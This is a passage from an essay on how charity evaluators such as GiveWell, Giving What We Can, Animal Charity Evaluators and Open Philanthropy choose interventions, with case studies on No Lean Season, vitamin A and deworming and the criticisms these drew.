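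*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary paper by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), offers an explanation. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 35 would send a migrant anyway, 30 would do so only with a loan, and 35 would not do so even with one. A loan officer can't tell for certain which households are in the second group. The lender judged its officers by how many migration loans they made, and their safest approach was to lend to families who were already planning to send someone. An officer who lent only to the first 35 households would do very well on that measure without increasing migration.

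In the small trials, officers had fewer households to cover and closer supervision. At scale, only a little over half of the households in the program remembered being offered a loan, and those most likely to migrate anyway were the most likely to remember. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into these households as into those that needed a loan to migrate. This evidence is indirect, since families already planning a trip may remember the offer better. But the researchers also tested whether migrants had crowded one another out of jobs, and found that having treated villages nearby slightly increased migration.

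Their theory doesn't explain why the loans had no effect in the new districts, where the households looked much the same. GiveWell didn't anticipate this in its revised estimate either. The pilots had raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points, so a gain of 12 points is at most about half of the pilot effect. In the new districts, expecting even 40 percent of that effect was far too optimistic.

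No Lean Season closed in 2019, before the results of the 2018 trial were ready. After receiving allegations of an improperly obtained government license and a request for a bribe, Evidence Action's leaders ended the contract with the organization that ran the program in Bangladesh. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* attributes the closure to the cost of finding a new partner, given the weak 2017 results. GiveWell thought the money would do more good elsewhere, though it did not call the program ineffective.

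GiveWell had taken a reasonable risk, and Evidence Action had retested the program at full scale, which few charities do. Without that trial, the monitoring would have shown only that many loans went to people who then migrated.

### Vitamin A

The evidence for vitamin A supplements is among the strongest in global health. In 11 large randomized trials, they reduced deaths among children aged six months to five years by an average of 19 percent. But in a podcast recorded in March 2026, Stephan Guyenet, a senior researcher at GiveWell, said the organization now expected a reduction of 1 to 11 percent, depending on the place, with a median of 4 percent.

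Most of the trials of vitamin A supplements took place in the 1980s and 1990s. Vitamin A strengthens children's defenses against infection, and GiveWell concluded that it mainly prevents deaths from diarrhea and measles. Vaccination has since made measles much rarer in many poor countries, so the supplements can prevent fewer deaths. GiveWell also thinks that fewer children now lack vitamin A, although this is hard to measure. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found a deficiency rate of either 54 or 1.2 percent, depending on the blood marker used.

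A dose lasts about four months. Children in the trials got one every five months on average, but the programs GiveWell funds deliver one every six months, which leaves children unprotected for longer. GiveWell therefore lowered its estimate of the effect by 17 percent.

Two outside researchers, Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek, found statistical signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by using only the 11 trials designed to measure deaths, since trials that big are hard to hide, and by asking two veterans of the field whether they knew of any others. Both were confident that there were none. This response is sensible, but it relies on the memory of people close to the research, one of whom had run some of the trials.

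In the most recent of the large trials, run in India from 1999 to 2004, deaths fell by only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. GiveWell gives this trial limited weight because the trial's staff probably reached fewer children than they reported. Even so, GiveWell's median estimate is also 4 percent.

GiveWell still funds the supplements because they cost only $1 to $2 per child per year. Suppose a program spends $150,000 to reach 100,000 children, of whom 1,000 would otherwise die that year. A 19 percent reduction in deaths would avert 190, at about $790 each. A 4 percent reduction would avert 40, at $3,750 each, which is still cheap, and a 1 percent reduction would avert ten, at $15,000 each. GiveWell's own estimates for the programs it supports range from about $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved.

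The choice of country or region can therefore matter as much as the choice of intervention. GiveWell used to support a program at a charity, but it now decides location by location. In 2017 it estimated that Helen Keller's program was about nine times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. For a 2025 grant covering eight countries, it estimated 25 times. Guyenet cautioned that the two estimates are hard to compare because the older one did not separate locations. GiveWell had also raised the value it placed on saving a young child's life, which increases its estimates for any program of this kind.

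A new trial would be the best way to settle the size of the effect, and GiveWell is exploring one. But because fewer children now die, a trial would need at least a million children in all but a few places. The children who would benefit most are often already receiving supplements, and researchers can't ethically withdraw the supplements to create a comparison group.

### Calls for proposals

In 2025 GiveWell began to advertise for organizations to deliver in-line chlorination, an intervention it had already chosen. A small device on a water tank's pipe adds chlorine as the water flows. People collecting the water don't have to add the chlorine themselves, as they do with the dispensers at rural water points, but they have to accept the taste, and someone has to adjust the device to each tank. In 2017 GiveWell had still rated the evidence for chlorinating water as "less compelling."

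GiveWell had relied heavily on one organization, Evidence Action, which did not work in some places where chlorination might be most cost-effective, such as parts of French-speaking Africa. In January 2025 GiveWell published a call for small pilots and said one could eventually become a top charity. It received more than 200 applications by the March deadline and put about $16 million into a first set of pilots.

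The pilots are in Somalia, Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Madagascar and Chad, and last 12 to 18 months. Julie Faller, a senior program officer at GiveWell, said in January 2026 that several organizations would try different ways of running the same intervention, all advised by someone who had helped develop the technology. GiveWell might then expand one approach everywhere, fund each where it works best, or conclude that the devices are not ready.

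Faller said some organizations could do work GiveWell wanted to fund but never proposed it because they did not know money was available. This supports Karnofsky's 2012 explanation. Charities had kept asking GiveWell what it wanted to pay for, and when it told them, many were willing to do it. The call also resembles the 2007 open application, except that applicants in 2007 chose the program and had to prove that it worked.

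GiveWell now also funds some of the research it relies on. In May 2025, it recommended $2.1 million for research on in-line chlorination, including a small randomized trial in two Nigerian states (GiveWell, *University of California, Berkeley*). In 2008, it relied almost entirely on research that others had already funded.

GiveWell has made similar calls for other interventions. In 2012 it had failed to find a way to support immunization, largely because Gavi, an international fund, already bought many of the vaccines. It now looks for organizations that can take vaccinators to remote communities where many families live too far from a clinic. In May 2026 GiveWell (2026) invited proposals for malaria pilots and research. Governments still run much of this work. However, according to MESA's *GiveWell RFI Call for Malaria Pilot Programs and Research* (2026), GiveWell could not fund health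 ministries directly through the malaria call, although ministry staff could join a proposal led by someone else.

GiveWell has also changed how it checks delivery. Charities usually hire survey firms to find out how many people they have reached, and GiveWell has begun to commission its own surveys for comparison. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, said in December 2025 that it was also trying phone interviews in which an AI chatbot questions health workers in northern Nigeria. GiveWell expected to spend about 1 percent of its grant money on such local research. That would be about $4 million a year, based on the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year, according to GiveWell (2026).

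One set of surveys suggests that independent data collection is worth funding. In spring 2025 GiveWell recommended about $926,000 for independent household surveys of Evidence Action's chlorine programs in Malawi and Uganda (GiveWell, *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action*). After independent data showed that the dispensers there reached fewer people than reported, GiveWell decided not to renew its support. It was then considering a pilot of modified dispensers in northern Nigeria, where the burden of disease is much higher and the same chlorine might save more lives (GiveWell 2026).

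## Use by other evaluators, and criticism, 2009 to 2026

Several other organizations choose interventions before charities. Most belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some adapted GiveWell's work and acknowledged it, while others independently came to ask questions in a similar order, partly because they read the same reference works.

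### Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. It launched in 2009 and at first did its own research. It looked up what it cost to avert a DALY by treating a disease, compared that with the figures for other diseases, and then looked for a charity that provided the treatment. Giving What We Can's *Tuberculosis* compares two estimates of the DALYs averted by $1,000 of treatment, 125 from DCP2's figures and 750 from the World Health Organization's. Giving What We Can couldn't explain the gap, but treatment looked highly cost-effective by either estimate, and the organization recommended the Stop TB Partnership.

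Deworming looked better still, at about $5 per DALY, and became Giving What We Can's top priority. Up to this point the two organizations seem to have developed in parallel, since both relied on DCP2. Giving What We Can borrowed from GiveWell after GiveWell found the errors in DCP2's deworming estimate. *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), by Giving What We Can, adopts GiveWell's replacement, which it converts to about $170 per DALY, but argues that deworming charities do better than this because they hand their programs over to governments. If a charity starts a program 20 years before the government would have and hands it over after two, its two years of spending lead to 20 years of treatment, ten times as much as it paid for. Giving What We Can thought a factor of five was plausible, which would bring $170 down to $34, but it had no good data on the real figure. It later stopped doing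 its own research and now relies on GiveWell and other organizations.

GiveWell and Giving What We Can had already disagreed about how much the choice of intervention should count. GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, from March 2010, concluded that a program's real cost-effectiveness depended most on who carried it out and how. William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, objected in the comments that August. He believed that health interventions in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 10,000, while charities carrying out the same intervention differed by a factor of about ten. He therefore thought a donor could do best by supporting a charity they knew little about, if its intervention was good enough.

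Karnofsky replied that a badly run charity might achieve nothing, or do harm. He also thought that much of the difference between published estimates was error. Suppose one intervention looks five times as cost-effective as another, and error accounts for half of the variation in such estimates. The best guess of the real advantage is then half the apparent gap on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A charity that delivered the weaker intervention a little more than twice as efficiently would make up the difference. Karnofsky's own rough calculation gave a similar answer.

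He was also concerned that if donors followed MacAskill's approach, charities would have a reason to describe their work as one of the top interventions but no reason to evaluate it.

The following year, the deworming figure was found to be wrong by a factor of about 100, which supported Karnofsky on the size of the errors. It did not show whether interventions varied more than charities doing the same work because, as he admitted, there was practically no information on how much those charities differed.

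In *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill gave more weight to the organization. He asked what a charity does, how cost-effective each program is, how strong the evidence for it is, how well the charity carries it out, and whether the charity needs more money. This is close to GiveWell's order, and the book openly relies on GiveWell's work, including an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for about $3,400. MacAskill used that figure to calculate that money spent on bednets did 500 times as much good as money spent treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer.

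In *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*, Guzey objects to this use of a figure that GiveWell had warned readers not to take literally. GiveWell told Guzey that it was happy with the book's presentation, and the book cautions that its figures are estimates.

Guzey also objects that MacAskill judges interventions by different measures of success. This objection is harder to answer, because a ranking made that way means little. MacAskill dismisses free textbooks because they raised test scores only for the best students, and praises deworming because it raised attendance. But the deworming trial also measured test scores and found no improvement.

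### Animals and new charities

Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, had far less research to work with. It has published reports on single interventions, such as leafleting and protests, but its 2023 method went further in separating the intervention from the organization. Its *Recommendation Criteria for Animal Advocacy Charities* describes how staff scored 77 combinations of an intervention and its intended outcome, along with 16 groups of animals and 196 countries. They then used each charity's main achievements to score how much it had accomplished for the money and how well. Finally, they multiplied the intervention's score by the implementation score.

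If both scores run from 1 to 7, an intervention rated 6 and carried out at level 3 gets 18 points, the same as an intervention rated 3 and carried out at level 6. A strong choice of intervention can therefore make up for mediocre implementation, and vice versa. The criteria cite GiveWell's warning against taking cost-effectiveness estimates literally, which shows some influence, but the scoring system differs from anything GiveWell used.

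By 2025 Animal Charity Evaluators had replaced the general scores with a closer study of each charity. Its *Evaluation Criteria* starts with a charity's theory of change, the steps by which its activities are supposed to help animals. Staff assess the strength of the evidence for each important step, then estimate the cost-effectiveness of selected programs. For these estimates they adapted Ambitious Impact's suffering-adjusted day, a unit that roughly represents a day of intense pain. That year Animal Charity Evaluators added Animal Welfare Observatory in Spain and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira in Brazil to its list, according to its *Announcing ACE’s 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025).

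This is roughly the opposite of GiveWell's move in 2008, which relied on trials run by others. Animal advocacy often has only small studies and case studies, and reviews that pool many studies are extremely rare, so an evaluator has to go back to the charity's own reasoning and records.

Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, starts with interventions and has no existing charities to choose from. It researches ideas, recruits people to carry out the best ones, trains them for two months and helps them find money. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that one of its plans allowed for at least 80 hours on each of ten ideas in each of four fields, or at least 3,200 hours in all, followed by practical guides to the eight ideas it recommended. An early result was Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to wheat flour in India. Charity Entrepreneurship supplied the idea, mentoring and a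 first grant. Since 2018 its program has helped launch more than 50 charities.

GiveWell also had some direct influence on Ambitious Impact. When Ambitious Impact's founders were planning their work in 2015, they considered ideas from GiveWell's list of charities it would like to see. Their solution to the shortage of good charities was much like the one GiveWell was adopting, though Ambitious Impact made founding charities its main work.

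### Choosing causes first

All of these groups still had to decide which problems to consider. The Life You Can Save's *How We Evaluate Charities* makes this a separate first step, before staff assess the intervention and then the organization. But The Life You Can Save works only on extreme poverty. A donor who wants to do the most good anywhere has to compare poverty with problems for which nobody can run a trial.

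Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, asked GiveWell to do this in February 2011. In a comment on its blog, he said it was quite possible that $1 million spent on a lobbyist somewhere would save more lives, on average, than the same money given to VillageReach. He wanted GiveWell to evaluate attempts at systematic change and to look at global catastrophic risks. Another reader answered that political questions were very hard to settle, that many organizations already worked on them, and that GiveWell would lose its reputation for neutrality. Beckstead agreed about politics in general but had narrower changes in mind, such as a standard of effectiveness for part of the American aid budget. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell was interested and felt more prepared after doing the "easy analysis," but that global health would produce results sooner.

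Seven months later, GiveWell set aside about a quarter of its research time for giving opportunities of any kind, with at least $1 million from donors to spend on them (Karnofsky 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs*). GiveWell's usual method required charities that could use almost any sum, because nobody knew how much donors would give, whereas GiveWell Labs could pay for a whole project. In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) added that the choice of field might matter more than any other decision a donor makes, so guessing at one and staying with it was dangerous.

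GiveWell Labs soon began to choose causes before looking for anything to fund. It wanted causes that could have a large impact and that other philanthropists neglected. *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, 2012) listed four: global health and nutrition, scientific research, better incentives for researchers, and global catastrophic risks. Of 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other catastrophic risk apart from climate change. By then GiveWell was advising Beckstead and some volunteers from Giving What We Can, who were collecting information on organizations working on these risks. Karnofsky conceded that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether such work succeeded.

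In *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) guessed that the best opportunities lay outside GiveWell's traditional work, and planned to give GiveWell Labs more than half of all research time. GiveWell Labs became a separate organization, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donors were Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. At a 2017 event, Open Philanthropy presented its approach as "hits-based giving," which Karnofsky called in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

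Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the idea with two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the organization considers them equally good. Its staff ask how important and neglected a problem is and how easy it is to make progress on, and they do not require strong evidence that a particular approach will work.

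One such bet was on campaigns to get food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. More than 2,700 companies committed to this, and Coefficient Giving credits their commitments with improving the lives of over 250 million birds a year. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for suppressing the mosquitoes that carry malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows that the chance is 10 percent. If it is 2 percent, the second grant prevents 100 deaths on average and is much the worse choice. Coefficient Giving also points to past successes, such as the research behind the birth control pill. These show that a single grant can have enormous effects, but not how many similar grants failed. The organization accepts that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. GiveWell's individual donors also had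 less reason to make such bets, since they could not spread their money over hundreds of them.

### Do results carry over?

The economist Angus Deaton has long argued that a randomized trial establishes an intervention's average effect among its participants, and that this average is a poor guide to its effect elsewhere unless researchers also know why the intervention worked. This objection applies directly to judging interventions first, which relies on trials from other places.

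Eva Vivalt, also an economist, measured the problem using results from 635 papers on 20 types of development program. The effects of the same type of program varied widely. For a typical combination of program and outcome, earlier results would correctly predict whether the effect in another study was positive or negative only about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Programs run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by researchers or charities. That matters for deworming, which governments often deliver.

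GiveWell shared some of these doubts. In its 2010 post on cost-effectiveness, it noted that the main deworming trial took place in a part of Kenya with very high infection rates, under unusually close supervision and with help from an experienced charity. It considered the trial's result optimistic for an ordinary program.

GiveWell has mainly responded by adjusting its estimates to each place. In 2020 it revised its deworming figures to better account for local infection levels, which changed the ranking of some programs. Kaplan, a GiveWell staff member, later reported that before another revision, its deworming estimates ranged from minus 1 times as cost-effective as cash for a program in Zanzibar to 38.3 times for one in Kenya. Given that range, a donor can learn little about a charity's cost-effectiveness just from knowing that it does deworming.

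Adjustments can also be too small. GiveWell attributed about a third of the benefit of bednets to children earning more as adults. McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) pointed out in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* that the evidence for this came from places with more malaria than those where the Against Malaria Foundation works. They thought correcting for the difference would lower the charity's total cost-effectiveness by around 17 percent, though they had low confidence in the figure.

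Vivalt's numbers cover many kinds of program, and GiveWell's 2008 argument implies that results should vary less when an intervention requires little change in behavior. But the vitamin A revision showed that even a pill can do less good when local disease patterns change. Testing each charity's own program would not solve the problem either, since No Lean Season failed at scale after successful trials in the same region.

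### Deworming and later earnings

Nearly all of the estimated benefit of deworming depends on a single trial in Kenya. Researchers followed the children into adulthood and found that those who had received extra years of treatment seemed to earn and spend more. GiveWell averaged the follow-up results to get a gain of about 11 percent, discounted it heavily, and assumed the remaining gain would last for 40 years of working life.

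In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to increase happiness, noticed that the gain seemed to be shrinking:

| Time after treatment | Measured gain in earnings and spending | GiveWell's estimate, if the decline is real |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 26% | 1.6% |
| About 15 years | 20% | 1.5% |
| About 20 years | 7% | 1.3% |

The measured decline is about 12 percent a year. Over 40 years, an effect that shrinks at that rate adds up to about eight times its first-year size, compared with 40 times if it stayed constant. The institute calculated that this would cut the total benefit by 60 percent, which would put nearly all of the deworming charities GiveWell recommended below its funding bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. GiveWell had known about the decline but had not publicly explained why it ignored it.

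Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that the organization had given the issue too little weight. He also argued for a higher starting value, which makes the total less sensitive to the decline. The institute's researchers accepted this as reasonable, and in February 2023 McGuire, Dupret and Plant lowered their estimate of the reduction to between 10 and 30 percent.

GiveWell settled on 10 percent. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, gave even odds that the decline was real. The follow-ups were imprecise, a quarter of the participants were still in school at the first one, and researchers did not count farm profits until the second. Cohen also looked at ten other studies of how childhood conditions affect adult income. Three found that the effect shrank over time, two found that it grew, and five were mixed.

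The right-hand column of the table shows why the correction was so small. Before considering the trial, GiveWell expected deworming to raise income by about 1 percent. The trial's figure of 11 percent raised that estimate only to 1.4 percent. The estimate therefore depended mostly on GiveWell's prior belief, as the institute had complained, and even a large change in the data could barely affect it. The institute was right that donors should be able to see how much of an estimate comes from evidence and how much from judgment, although it is sensible to be skeptical of a surprisingly large result from one trial.

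Others have reached different estimates from much the same material. SoGive, another charity evaluator, openly adapted its model from GiveWell's. In *Economic losers*, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues estimated that deworming was 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, while GiveWell's estimate at the time was 12 to 19 times.

The argument over declining earnings would arise for cost-effectiveness estimates of any charity with long-term benefits. Relying on one trial is a bigger problem for a method that starts with interventions, because a mistake about the Kenyan trial would have affected all four of GiveWell's recommended deworming programs.

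### Politics and harm

The political scientist Emily Clough argued in 2015 that charities can weaken public services. If a charity opens a good clinic, the families most able to demand better care may leave the government's clinic, and officials then feel less pressure to improve it for the poorer families who remain. A trial of the charity's clinic would probably miss this because it measures effects on patients, not on the government.

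This objection is more serious for private schools and clinics than for most of what GiveWell recommends. Deworming charities usually work through governments, and Giving What We Can valued them partly for handing their programs over to those governments. GiveWell's models also allow for the chance that a charity's money replaces government spending, though lost political pressure is much harder to quantify.

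A related complaint is that GiveWell overlooks political change. In 2015 a speaker from the Center for Global Development told a conference of effective altruists that changing rich countries' policies could do more good than digging wells or building schools. MacAskill had already praised the think tank's work, according to the center's *Doing Good Is No Place for Emotion* (2015). GiveWell's preference for measurable services comes more from its standard of proof than from starting with interventions. It already asked for measured results in 2007, when it judged charities one by one, and Ambitious Impact starts with interventions but includes health policy among its fields.

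The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in 2024 that GiveWell advertises the lives its charities save without giving the same prominence to the people they may harm. GiveWell's reviews do discuss possible negative effects, but a donor who reads only the cost per life saved will not see that discussion. This criticism applies to any evaluator that reduces a charity's work to one number, whether it starts by judging interventions or charities.

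Leaving a harm out of a calculation has the same effect as assuming it is zero. Deworming drugs are a mild example. GiveWell listed harm from the drugs among the factors that the published estimates seemed to omit because nobody could quantify them. A reader of GiveWell's 2010 post found a study from Uganda in which researchers asked 346 people about side effects after treatment for schistosomiasis. Only about a fifth reported none, though most of the effects were mild and passed within a day.
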